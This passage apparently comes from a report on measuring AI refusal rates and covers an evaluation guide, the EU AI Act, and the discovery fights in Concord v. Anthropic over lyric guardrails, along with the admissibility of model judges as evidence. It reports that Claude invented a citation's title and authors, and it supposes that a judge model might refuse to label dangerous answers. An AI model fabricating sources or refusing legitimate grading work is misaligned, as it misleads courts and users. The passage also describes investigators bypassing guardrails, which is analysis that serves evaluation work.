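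*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, expressly excludes refusal testing from its scope. It groups refusal testing with safeguard testing and red-teaming, and leaves all three for possible future publications. It also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, the design of new evaluations and the interpretation of results, all of which are involved in a claim that refusals are stable.

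Much of the general advice still applies to refusals. Evaluators should run several trials per item, report uncertainty, and record the temperature, the provider and whether safeguards were on. According to the guide, outputs vary even at temperature 0, for example because of batching. The guide also notes that scoring an item by the majority of its responses measures something different from scoring it by the average, and it suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

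The guide recommends that evaluators check a model judge against human labels on a representative sample and keep the judge's logs. It suggests several judges or prediction-powered inference as further options. This is good general advice, but a representative sample contains few compliances if the model nearly always refuses. With a compliance rate of 2%, a random sample of 200 responses would include about four compliances, too few to measure how often the judge misses them.

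Other advice has to be reversed for refusal tests, because capability testers treat a refusal as an obstacle. The guide describes evaluators adjusting their prompts over successive runs to reduce refusals and see what the model can do. In a refusal test, that would be a deliberate search for compliance, and the tester would have to report it as one. The guide also mentions scanning transcripts for keywords from refusal phrases. This may be adequate for spotting an unwanted refusal in a mathematics test, but it is a poor way to calculate a refusal rate.

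The guide's rule for splitting data would be worth adopting in attack tests. Under this rule, evaluators tune prompts on one set of items and report results on another. The guide suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the items for the final test as a starting point. A red team with 300 harmful requests would therefore reserve 60 to 90. If the tuned attack failed on all of them, the 95% upper bound on its success rate would be between 3% and 5%, assuming independent results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that the absolute size of the sets matters more than the percentages, as it does here.

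The guide does not address most of what makes refusal tests hard to compare. An evaluator who follows it fully must still decide which requests to include, whether two wordings ask for the same thing, how to label partial compliance, whether to count blocked requests as refusals, and how long to search for a failure. Two evaluators could therefore follow the guide and publish very different refusal rates for the same model.

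### Binding duties in the European Union

The AI Act is binding, but its duties on this subject apply only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models and others with a comparable impact. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models with standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, conduct and document adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. It sets no refusal rate, number of repeats or permitted error rate for a judge that grades responses.

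The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific but voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Those that don't sign still have the legal duties and must show by other adequate means that they meet them. A breach of the Code is therefore not automatically a breach of the Act.

The network's guide notes that Appendix 3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter calls for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility in model evaluations. For a refusal test, internal validity would require evidence that the measured rate comes from the model and not from judge errors or faulty scripts. External validity concerns whether the result holds outside the test, where users choose their own wording and the provider's filters may be on. Reproducibility would require giving another evaluator the prompts, settings and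 labeling rules, or at least confidential access to them.

Under the chapter, signatories should also test whether their safety measures work as planned and whether people could get around them, including by jailbreaking. Training a model to refuse is one such measure. This provision is closer to a demand for evidence of stable refusals than anything in the network's guide. But the chapter deals with systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so it has little bearing on the requests for song lyrics that produced many of Larsen's flips.

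Signatories report their evaluations and safety measures to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For refusal claims, access to documents and models may matter more than the fines. An outside researcher can't see the prompts behind a score of 98%, but the Commission can ask for them, along with the responses and the judge's labels, and have someone else rerun the test.

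## Concord v. Anthropic: a court asks how often guardrails work

In the United States, a company's opponent in a lawsuit can sometimes get the responses behind a refusal claim through discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other relevant evidence. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a copyright case in a federal court in California, the parties have argued in detail about how many of Claude's responses to sample and whether a party that shows the prompts that worked must also show the ones that failed.

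The music publishers Universal Music Group, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023, alleging that it copied the lyrics of about 500 songs to train Claude and that Claude reproduces those lyrics for users. Anthropic argues that the training is fair use, which US copyright law allows without a license. It also points to its guardrails, which are meant to stop Claude from reproducing lyrics.

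Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit* reports that Anthropic agreed to guardrails in January 2025 and that the court approved the agreement. In March, Judge Eumi Lee refused to stop Anthropic from training on the publishers' lyrics during the case because the publishers had not shown irreparable harm. Neither the agreement nor the ruling settled how often the guardrails work.

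A single response that reproduces a song can matter to a copyright claim, even if such responses are rare. But both sides also make claims about frequency. The publishers have alleged infringement on a massive scale, and Anthropic argues that people hardly ever ask Claude for lyrics.

### The fight over sample size

The parties were arguing over hundreds of millions of records from September 2023 to March 2024, each containing a user's prompt and Claude's output. Searching all of them was impractical. On March 25, 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen, who handles the discovery disputes, ordered Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant" sample (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes*, 2025). The sample had to cover the periods before and after the lawsuit began and keep each output with its prompt. She also barred Anthropic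 from arguing later that the sample was unrepresentative, but that does not establish that the sample is representative.

The parties couldn't agree on a size. Chen (2025), in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal*, set out the usual formula for a very large set of records. Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, pointed out that "statistically significant" normally describes the result of a test and took the court to mean "representative". The formula is

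$$n = \frac{Z^2(1-p)}{pE^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of records, $p$ is the expected share of records in which a user asks for lyrics, $E$ is the relative margin of error, and $Z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It comes from the standard error of a proportion, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Multiplying that by $Z$ gives the margin of error, dividing by $p$ makes the margin relative, and solving for $n$ gives the formula.

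Both sides calculated with a prevalence of 0.006%, or 6 records in 100,000, although the publishers accepted this figure only for the sake of argument. A relative margin of 25% then means an estimate somewhere between 0.0045% and 0.0075%. Chen's calculation was

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.99994}{0.00006 \times 0.25^2} \approx 1{,}024{,}000$$

Anthropic therefore proposed a sample of 1 million records. The publishers wanted a margin of 5%, one-fifth of Anthropic's. Because the formula squares the margin, this requires 25 times as many records, or about 25.6 million. The publishers asked for 24.5 million, and a correction for sampling from a finite set of records could explain the difference.

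In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), the publishers argue that 5% is a common margin and that 25% is at the outer edge of normal practice. They also object to using a single prevalence for many kinds of prompt. The objection is reasonable, since a sample that measures all lyric requests well may contain almost no examples of a rarer kind.

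Their other argument is weaker. They say a sample of 1 million could miss rare but important events, such as an Anthropic founder asking Claude for lyrics. But random sampling is a poor way to find a particular record. If the full set had 500 million records, even a sample of 24.5 million would have only a 5% chance of including it. A search by username would find it directly, and the March order had already required Anthropic to make its employees' usernames available.

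Anthropic replied that statisticians accept a 25% margin for very rare events and that a larger sample would cost more to review for little benefit. It also called the publishers inconsistent for alleging that countless users ask for lyrics while wanting a sample suited to events as rare as lightning strikes. The formula supports Anthropic on this point. If lyric requests were ten times as common as assumed, 1 million records would give a margin of about 8%.

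The parties also disagreed about how to choose the records. The publishers proposed taking them from fixed days around the date of the lawsuit. Chen objected that those days might be unusual, partly because the publishers' own agents could have been testing Claude then.

### The court's answer, and a false citation

Judge van Keulen decided the matter on May 23 in the *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). At the hearing, the publishers' expert had accepted margins between 5% and 25%, and Chen had accepted margins between 10% and 50%, so both considered anything from 10% to 25% valid. The judge ordered 5 million records, a margin of about 11.3% under the formula, and explained that this balanced the burden on Anthropic against the needs of the case. Anthropic had to select the records at random, half from before the lawsuit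 and half from after it.

To support the 25% margin, Chen's declaration cited an article under a false title and attributed it to people who had never written together. Anthropic's lawyers explained that someone had found a real article through a Google search and then used Claude to format the reference. Claude invented the title and the authors, and a manual check missed the error. The publishers asked the court to strike the whole declaration. Judge van Keulen struck only paragraph 9, which argued that a 25% margin is widely accepted, but she wrote that the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration and that this was a factor in her conclusion.

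No one can say how many more records Anthropic had to produce because of the error. The margin the court chose is close to the strict end of the range that both experts accepted, and the sample is five times as large as the one Anthropic proposed. Chen's own testimony that a 10% margin would be valid could have led to the same result. But losing paragraph 9 left Anthropic without written support for a 25% margin when it most needed that support.

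The sample is split equally between two periods, which complicates the 11.3% figure. The first period lasted 27 days and the second 156, so half of the sample comes from about 15% of the days. The equal split helps compare Claude before and after the lawsuit, but to estimate a rate for the full six months, an analyst has to weight each half by its share of all records. If Claude had handled the same number of prompts every day, the margin of error for the six-month rate would be about 14%.

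### What five million records can measure

The $p$ in the formula is the share of records in which users ask for lyrics, not the share of those requests for which the guardrails fail. The parties chose the sample size without a formula for the failure rate. Only lyric requests provide evidence about that rate, and they are a tiny part of the sample. The table assumes that 0.006% of records contain lyric requests and that the guardrails fail for 10% of those requests.

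| Sample | Records | Margin for the prevalence | Expected lyric requests | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | 1 million | 25% | 60 | 4.7% to 20.1% |
| Court's order | 5 million | 11% | 300 | 7.1% to 13.9% |
| Publishers' proposal | 24.5 million | 5% | 1,470 | 8.6% to 11.6% |

The 5 million records therefore provide about as much evidence about the guardrails as a test with 300 requests. Comparing the two periods would leave only about 150 requests in each. If the failure rate fell from 20% to 10% after the lawsuit, the interval for the improvement would run from about 2 to 18 percentage points.

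Repeated requests for the same song would widen these intervals further, and an investigator's requests are especially likely to resemble each other. The sample also includes the publishers' own prompts, so fewer than 300 requests would remain for measuring what happens to other users.

Counting failures only among explicit lyric requests would miss some of them. Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers file amended lyrics lawsuit against Anthropic* describes an example from the complaint: investigators asked for a song about the death of Buddy Holly, and Claude returned the words of "American Pie". The prompt didn't name an existing song or ask for existing lyrics, so a reviewer looking for lyric requests would have skipped it. To find such cases, someone has to compare all 5 million outputs with the lyrics, even those whose prompts seem unrelated.

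### Must investigators disclose the prompts that failed?

The publishers had hired investigators to test Claude. By May 2025 the publishers had handed over 4,659 records from these tests, which they described as everything they had relied on. Anthropic asked for the remaining records. It argued that examples of Claude reproducing lyrics would prove little about how easily it does so if the investigators had needed hundreds of unsuccessful attempts to get them.

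Judge van Keulen refused Anthropic's request in the May order. US courts protect work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit. She agreed with an earlier decision in a case against OpenAI that a lawyer's prompts can reveal how the lawyer thinks about the case. A party loses some of this protection when it uses the material as evidence, but only as far as fairness requires. At that stage the publishers had cited their prompts only as examples, and it wasn't clear how they would try to prove that infringement was easy or widespread. She left Anthropic free to make a narrower request later.

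By October the publishers' plans were clearer, and Judge van Keulen partly changed course. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025) quotes her reasoning. She saw that the publishers meant to attack the guardrails with statistics from Anthropic's records, such as the sample of 5 million, and with their investigators' success in getting lyrics on particular dates, presumably after the guardrails were in place. She reasoned that if the publishers were going to show that the guardrails had failed some number of times, Anthropic should be able to show how often they had not failed.

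Her order required the publishers to go through the 5 million records and disclose three numbers:

- how many of the records came from the publishers or their agents
- how many of those prompts produced song lyrics
- how many triggered the guardrails or otherwise produced no lyrics

She still refused to make them reveal their investigators' usernames, because Anthropic could have used these to find the protected prompts.

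The three numbers give a success rate for the investigators' prompts within the sample, but not quite a failure rate for the guardrails. Suppose the investigators sent 100 prompts, of which 20 produced lyrics, 50 triggered a guardrail and 30 produced something else, such as invented words for the right song. The publishers would report 100, 20 and 80, a success rate of 20%. But if Claude would not have reproduced the real lyrics in those 30 cases even without guardrails, the guardrails had only 70 chances to work and failed in 20 of them, or 29%. Reporting guardrail refusals separately from other unsuccessful outputs would show the difference.

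### A second set of records

The two sides then disagreed about another 15,000 or so records, which Anthropic had found by searching the same six months for lyrics and titles of the songs in the case. Anthropic had wanted to count a title as a match only if it appeared within 5 words of "lyrics," but Judge van Keulen's March order set the limit at 20 so that the search would not miss relevant prompts.

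Anthropic asked for the same three counts for this set. It argued that the publishers planned to use the set as evidence against the guardrails and that without the counts nobody would know the "denominator", the number of attempts behind the successes. The publishers replied that they would rely only on other users' records from this set. They also argued that a keyword search isn't a random sample, so figures from it could mislead, and that Anthropic might work backward from the counts to identify undisclosed prompts.

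The publishers are right that this set can't give a fair failure rate. A search for lines from a song will find outputs that reproduce them, but it will miss a refusal unless the refusal or the prompt contains those lines. The set therefore probably overrepresents failures, and Anthropic's three counts would not correct that. The set can still provide a minimum number of failures. If reviewers confirm that 500 of the records contain lyrics that Claude gave to ordinary users, Claude did so at least 500 times in those six months, whatever the denominator.

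Anthropic wanted a ruling before November 3, when it was due to question the publishers' investigator under oath. Meanwhile, it asked Judge Lee to reverse the parts of the October order that had gone against it.

In December, Judge van Keulen went much further and ordered the publishers to produce all the prompts and outputs from the investigation that followed the lawsuit, "negative as well as positive" (quoted in *Split decision*, a post on the law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World). The order covers prompts that investigators and the publishers' own witnesses submitted, even if lawyers wrote them. She explained that the publishers had now made the investigation an issue in the case and that Anthropic needed the material to cross-examine their witnesses effectively. According to the blog, Anthropic also gets the total number of prompts from the investigations before and after the suit, but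 it gets the unsuccessful prompts themselves only from the later one.

The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World calls the order a huge victory for Anthropic and agrees with it. Its author later took part in a brief supporting Anthropic, as he notes in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*, but the argument for disclosure doesn't depend on which side makes it.

### Why the denominator matters

The blog compares an investigator who gets lyrics from 1% of prompts with one who gets them from 100%. Either could fill a court filing with genuine examples, and a reader who saw only those examples couldn't tell which rate they came from.

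As with Cloudflare's examples, the publishers' successful prompts prove that Claude *can* reproduce the lyrics but not how often it does. The rate depends on the total number of prompts the investigators sent. Suppose all 4,659 records the publishers had produced by May 2025 contained lyrics. The success rate would be 93% if the investigators had sent 5,000 prompts and 0.9% if they had sent 500,000.

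The unsuccessful prompts could show something the total alone can't, which is whether an investigator got the lyrics on the first try with a plain question or on the fortieth after learning which wordings the guardrails caught. Forty prompts that build on each other are closer to one trial than to forty, as with Kaur's red-team campaigns. The full record would also show whether investigators repeated successful prompts, which would raise the success rate without revealing any new weakness.

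Even a complete record of an investigation gives a rate only for the investigators' prompts. Ordinary users might get around the guardrails far less often than investigators who worked hard at it, while a determined user might succeed more often than investigators who gave up quickly. A random sample of real use avoids this problem because it reflects what users actually ask, but it contains few lyric requests, as the table shows, and perhaps hardly any from people who tried to get around a guardrail.

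The same reasoning applies to a developer that publishes a few refusals to show that its model is safe. The developer has also left out how many prompts it tried, and an opponent could fairly ask for the ones the model answered.

### Test prompts in Getty Images v Stability AI

The High Court in London faced a similar problem with images in Getty Images v Stability AI, decided in November 2025. Getty, which licenses photographs, had sued the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, partly over generated images that carried Getty's watermarks. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the court recognized that images produced by investigators and by users "in the wild" have different value as evidence. Users' images may be better evidence of ordinary use, because an investigator may use extraordinary methods.

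An investigator could, for instance, paste in the exact caption of a photograph from Getty's website. A watermark in the result would prove that the model can produce one. It would show what customers receive only if they write prompts like that often enough.

Judge van Keulen made a related point in December, when she treated the investigators' methods as relevant both to the guardrails' effectiveness and to whether the results resembled normal use of Claude. Unlike the High Court, which had held a trial and was deciding what the evidence proved, she was deciding what evidence one side had to give the other, so her order leaves open how much weight the investigators' results deserve.

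### What the parties made of the evidence in 2026

Neither the 2025 discovery orders nor an October 2025 decision on whether the publishers' claim of contributory infringement (helping others to infringe) could proceed found that Claude's guardrails work or that they fail. *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, explains that the publishers used the guardrails to argue that Anthropic knew about infringing outputs. They said the guardrails alerted Anthropic to lyrics by analyzing prompts and outputs. The court let the claim proceed because, at that stage, it was deciding only whether the allegations were plausible, not whether they were true.

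In March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Lee to rule for them on direct infringement and fair use without a trial. Their motion, Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), calls the guardrails an "after-the-fact adoption". Anthropic filed its own motion in April. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic argues that it has long used guardrails and later strengthened them, that whoever writes a prompt is responsible for any infringing output, and that the publishers' agents prompted many of the disputed outputs. The article also reports that the publishers had dropped their contributory claim and another claim based on users' infringement.

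Infobae's *Un juez de California decidirá si Anthropic puede usar letras de canciones* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that, in the sample of 5 million, the publishers or their agents made more than 83% of the requests that produced lyrics from the songs in the case, often while trying to get around the filters. Anthropic argues that it makes no sense for users to pay for Claude and then try to bypass its filters for lyrics that are free online.

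If the 83% figure is right, most of the reproductions in the sample are poor evidence of what ordinary users receive. But the figure describes who made the successful requests, not how often the guardrails stopped a request. It could be just as high if the guardrails blocked nothing and few people besides the investigators asked for these songs. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of requests that got no lyrics.

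The sample's unequal periods could also affect the figure. Suppose it contained 60 reproductions, 45 from before the lawsuit and 15 from after it, and the publishers' agents had prompted 42 of the first group and 8 of the second. They would account for 83% of the sampled reproductions. But if the number of prompts per day was constant, each record from the later period represents almost six times as many records as one from the earlier period. Weighting the records accordingly would reduce the agents' share of reproductions over the six months to about 67%. Infobae doesn't report whether Anthropic's analysis made this adjustment.

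The argument about free lyrics also doesn't explain reproductions that users weren't trying to get, as when someone asks for a new song and receives "American Pie."

PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) summarizes another argument about guardrails that the publishers made against Anthropic in August. They argued that guardrails prove Anthropic controls what Claude outputs, which would make Anthropic itself responsible for the copying. This argument depends only on the guardrails existing, so it would be just as strong if they worked 99% of the time.

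Anthropic replied in September that the purpose of training could not have been to reproduce lyrics, since Claude has guardrails against doing so. PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cited an expert who calls its current guardrails "extremely effective". The summary gives no failure rate. The 5 million records can't be used to calculate one for the current guardrails, because they end in March 2024 and Anthropic has strengthened the guardrails since the dispute began. Showing that the current guardrails are effective would take a new sample or test.

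Judge Lee heard the motions on October 21 and did not rule that day. The publishers' lawyer told her that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for "synthetic" lyrics in six months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence*. These are requests for new lyrics, so even a perfect guardrail against copying existing songs could let nearly all of them through. The judge questioned the publishers' claim that such lyrics threaten the market for their own.

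At another hearing on October 30, she complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue (Atkins, 2026, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). The publishers' motion uses three categories: responses to direct requests for lyrics, existing lyrics in response to other prompts, and new lyrics based on existing songs. A guardrail could fail at a different rate for each, and it is unclear what would count as a failure for the third. By the end of October 2026, the court had made no finding on how effective the guardrails are.

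*Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on November 4 a judge dismissed claims over more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to amend them. The claims were part of the publishers' second lawsuit, which concerns Anthropic's alleged use of pirated copies, and the judge did not rule on the guardrails in dismissing them.

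## Whether a court will accept a model as judge

The discovery orders in *Concord* decided which records each side had to hand over. Such records must be labeled before anyone can calculate a refusal rate, and when there are millions of them, a language model will often do the labeling. Before an expert witness can present the totals in a US federal court, the judge must decide whether to admit the expert's opinion.

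### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The witness needs suitable knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, and the party offering the testimony must show that, more likely than not:

1. the expert's specialized knowledge will help decide a fact in the case
2. the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
3. it comes from reliable principles and methods
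4. the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The phrase "more likely than not", added in December 2023, applies to these four requirements and not to individual labels, so labeling 51% of responses correctly doesn't make a model judge reliable.

Courts may differ on how strictly to check the second requirement. According to a Supreme Court petition quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sommerville v. Union Carbide Corp*, two federal appeals courts always leave challenges to an expert's factual basis to the jury. Five others, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, require the judge to find the basis sufficient first. The Chamber supported the petition, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on May 26, 2026. If the petition is right, a judge in California should be more willing than a judge in some other states to exclude a refusal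 study based on a handful of prompts.

For the third requirement, courts look to *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision that lists several factors for judging whether a method is reliable. The list is flexible, and no single factor is decisive.

*Testability.* "The model's refusals are stable" is too vague to test, but the other side's expert can test "The model fully complied with fewer than 1% of these 2,000 prompts in March" by reading the saved responses and counting again.

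*Peer review and publication.* Both sides could cite published work on model judges, one using the audit by Lin and colleagues and the other using *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Neither paper shows how the expert's judge performed on the responses in the lawsuit, so a court should give more weight to a human audit of those responses than to either paper.

*Known or potential error rate.* A developer offering a study to prove that its model refuses has to account mainly for compliance the model judge missed, while a plaintiff trying to prove that the model complies has to account mainly for refusals it mislabeled as compliance. *Daubert* sets no maximum error rate, so a model judge with a high but measured rate could still pass if the expert corrects for it.

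A written labeling rubric and exclusion rules fixed before the run would help an expert show that standards control the method. The international network's guide tells evaluators to check a model judge against human labels. The guide is voluntary and doesn't cover refusal tests, but an opposing lawyer can still ask why the expert skipped the check.

*General acceptance.* An expert could fairly say that researchers commonly use model judges. But many of those researchers also check the judge's labels against human labels, and acceptance of that practice doesn't extend to using a judge without the check.

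A study can do well on all of these factors and still fail the fourth requirement of Rule 702, for example if an expert checks a model judge on short English responses and then uses it on long transcripts of an agent writing code. The Supreme Court held in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) that a court may exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. There is a gap of that kind between "it refused these 400 prompts" and "it refuses such requests however users word them."

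### In re Mosaic LLM Litigation

A federal court in San Francisco has been asked to exclude an expert for relying on a language model. The case is *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, in which authors are suing the software company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML over the use of their books, including copies in Books3, a collection of pirated books. Databricks argued that the allegations concerned only early development of its model DBRX, not the training of the final version. Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors' AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Judge Charles Breyer let the case continue in April 2026.

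The authors' expert used ChatGPT in testing whether an AI model had memorized the authors' work. Usually in such a test, a researcher prompts the tested model, gives its output to a second model (often with the original text) and asks the second model how closely the output matches the original.

The defendants want the court to exclude the expert. Mealey's *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026), a legal news report from July 1, summarizes their argument that, given the limitations of language models, prompting ChatGPT and parroting its outputs doesn't make someone an expert. Mealey's *Authors* (2026), from August 18, reports the authors' response. They argue that their witness is an expert in training and using language models, that he easily meets a low standard for admissibility, and that using a model for testing is no reason to exclude his opinion that the model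 memorizes authors' styles as well as their works.

A lawyer can ask an expert why two passages match, and the expert can defend the answer or concede a mistake. If the expert is only "parroting" ChatGPT's verdict, the lawyer has nobody to question about the reasons for it. The lawyer could ask ChatGPT, but its explanation might not describe how it reached the verdict.

The authors can reply that experts routinely rely on instruments they didn't build. A chemist can testify about a mass spectrometer's readings without being able to make one. This is a good reply if the expert designed the test and knows how often the instrument is wrong. His experience with language models shows that he could find out the error rate, but not that he did. The authors' emphasis on his qualifications therefore answers only part of the objection, because a well-qualified expert can still use an unreliable method.

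A control would help a court decide between these positions. The expert could have ChatGPT compare the tested model's output with books the model could not have seen, such as those published after its training. If ChatGPT reported memorization in 40 of 100 comparisons with the authors' books and 35 of 100 with the unseen books, the test would provide little evidence of memorization, but it would provide a lot if the second number were 1.

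Judge Breyer has not yet decided whether to admit the testimony. A clerk's notice moved the hearing on the motions from October 30 to December 18, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's case-tracking page, *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, listed no ruling on the motions as of December 4. The briefs are only the parties' arguments, so neither side can cite *Mosaic* as accepting or rejecting a model judge.

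According to the same page, OpenAI moved in separate litigation to strike a paper on "dilution" and an expert report based on it. The authors' lawyers in *Mosaic* then filed a notice about the paper with Judge Breyer. A lawyer who relies on a published study of model judges should expect similar attacks on the study.

### What would carry over from memorized text to refusals

If Judge Breyer rules on whether an expert may use a language model as a measuring instrument, or on what checks the expert must run first, his reasoning could apply almost unchanged to evidence about refusals. A ruling that this witness lacks the right background would apply much less.

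Some of the evidence can be checked without ChatGPT, though. When a model reproduces a passage from a book, a simple program can compare the two texts word for word, and a juror can check the match by eye. A refusal has no original text to compare with, so the model judge has to be checked against human labels, and people disagree about partial compliance. In this respect, a claim about refusals is more like the expert's claim about style than his claim about copied works. If a court accepted the model judge only because somebody could verify the copied passages directly, that reasoning would give little support to a refusal study.

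The two claims also need different amounts of evidence. One long verbatim passage can establish that a model memorized that passage, so an expert can defend a memorization claim by reading every match the judge reports and discarding the false ones. A claim that a model reliably refuses is about a rate, so the expert must also read a sample of the responses the judge didn't flag.

The judge's own training can make it unreliable in both kinds of case. ChatGPT may itself have memorized a famous book, so it might recognize a passage from a few words and overstate the match. In a refusal study, the judge's safety training might make it decline to label a dangerous answer.

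Both opinions would also have trouble meeting Rule 702's first requirement, that the opinion help decide the case. Copyright doesn't protect an author's style as such, so the defendants could argue that an opinion about memorized style doesn't help to prove infringement. And if the dispute is whether a model gave users dangerous instructions, an expert who counts phrases such as "I can't help" hasn't measured whether it did.

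### Two decisions about keeping the prompts

An opponent can't test a model judge without knowing what the expert asked it. In May 2026, a federal court in Connecticut ruled that an expert's prompts had to be disclosed in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, an environmental group's lawsuit against the oil company. The order concerns access to the prompts, so it doesn't establish whether work done with a language model is reliable.

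The federal rules of procedure already require a retained expert's report to include the facts or data the expert considered. They also protect drafts of the report and most communications with the lawyers. In a refusal study, the instructions to the model judge are a central part of the method and could hardly count as a mere draft. It is less clear whether the rules would protect a request to ChatGPT to improve the wording of the report's introduction. The publishers in *Concord* at first kept their investigators' unsuccessful prompts private as material prepared for the lawsuit, but their situation was different, because an expert who testifies puts the work behind the opinion in issue from the start.

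In *Matter of Weber*, a dispute over a family trust decided by a New York Surrogate's Court in 2024, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to check his damages calculation. He could not recall his prompts or say which sources Copilot had relied on. He testified that using such tools was generally accepted in his field, but offered nothing to support this.

The court then entered the same question about the growth of a $250,000 investment into Copilot on three court computers and got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and slightly more than $951,000. The answers differed by only about 0.3%, but the court held that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question. It concluded that lawyers must disclose evidence generated by AI before offering it, and that courts should hold a hearing on whether to admit it. *Weber* doesn't apply *Daubert*, because New York courts use an older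 test, *Frye*, which depends mainly on whether the relevant field generally accepts a method. The decision also doesn't bind federal courts.

The court was right to distrust a figure that nobody could reproduce, but variation alone is a poor reason to reject a model judge. Human labelers vary too, and an expert can measure a model judge's variation, as Larsen did with identical responses. A model judge that always gives the same label could still be wrong every time, so consistency can't replace a comparison with human labels. The problem with the *Weber* expert's evidence was that, without the prompt, no one could tell random variation from the effect of a badly worded question.

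Missing records can also hide the fact that an expert chose among several results. An expert who tried the three judges that Park and colleagues compared, but disclosed only one, could have changed the measured rate of harmful compliance by almost ten points without changing any responses. The record should therefore include any judges and instructions that the expert tried and abandoned, along with the final prompts, the model version, the settings, the responses and the labels.

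It is safer to disclose the use of a model early. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025), a law firm article, describes *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care*, a Utah medical billing case. The plaintiff learned only at the expert's deposition that the expert had used ChatGPT to help write his report, which apparently contained many false quotations and citations. The plaintiff's side asked to replace him, while the defendants asked the court to exclude him and order payment of their costs.

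### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, but a party might offer a spreadsheet of a model's labels with no expert to explain it. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to cover such evidence and released it for public comment in August 2025.

The draft covers machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. A court may admit such evidence only if it meets Rule 702's four requirements. The draft exempts "the output of simple scientific instruments", which would include a thermometer reading but not a language model's finding that 99% of responses were refusals.

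The proposal would not have affected a case like *Mosaic*, where an expert presents the results and Rule 702 already applies. It would have mattered if, for example, a developer had an office manager submit the output of an automatic refusal test.

Some critics considered the rule unnecessary because courts could already demand an expert for complicated machine evidence. The Justice Department's representative on the committee voted against publishing it. Others feared that a rule for evidence offered without an expert would encourage parties not to call one, leaving the other side with nobody to cross-examine. Some also complained that the draft didn't define "machine-generated evidence" or "simple scientific instruments", so lawyers might argue over ordinary software that courts have admitted for years.

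The objection about missing experts is particularly strong for refusal tests. To decide whether a set of labels is reliable, a judge would need to know how the tester treated partial compliance and blocked requests, and would have no one to question if the party submitted only a spreadsheet. Still, the draft would have required the party to prove the labels were reliable before using them, which is better than admitting them because they look like ordinary business records.

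In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance proposed Rule 707, so the rule is not in force. The committee planned a conference for the autumn. A party that offers a model's labels without an expert must still authenticate them under the existing Rule 901, for example by showing that the system produces an accurate result. The opponent can argue that the labels amount to expert opinion and need a witness who satisfies Rule 702.

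### Admissible evidence can still be weak

When a court admits a study, it decides only that the jury, or the judge if there is no jury, may consider it. *Daubert* describes cross-examination and contrary evidence as the proper ways to attack "shaky but admissible evidence".

The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, reports a ruling of this kind about an expert named Sawyer, who had failed to verify the sources cited in his report, some of which AI had invented. The ruling did not exclude his opinions, because they otherwise came from reliable scientific methods, and it left the failure as a matter for trial. District Judge Renée Marie Bumb never decided whether the ruling was correct, because she had already ruled for the defendants on other grounds, which made their appeal on this point moot.

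Sawyer's case would offer limited help to an expert who used a model judge without checking its labels. A court can disregard a false citation and still consider the scientific analysis, much as Judge van Keulen struck one paragraph of Chen's declaration in *Concord* and kept the rest. If the labels in a refusal study are unreliable, no separate analysis remains, because the refusal rate is only a count of those labels.

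A sound study may also support one claim but not another. Suppose an expert's judge model flags 10 of 1,000 responses as compliance and a person confirms all 10. If an audit has shown that the judge model catches most compliance, a court could reasonably admit this evidence and find that the tested model usually refused the prompts in the study. The same evidence would disprove a claim that the tested model never complied, and it wouldn't support an advertised failure rate below 1%.

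## How regulators test a company's claim

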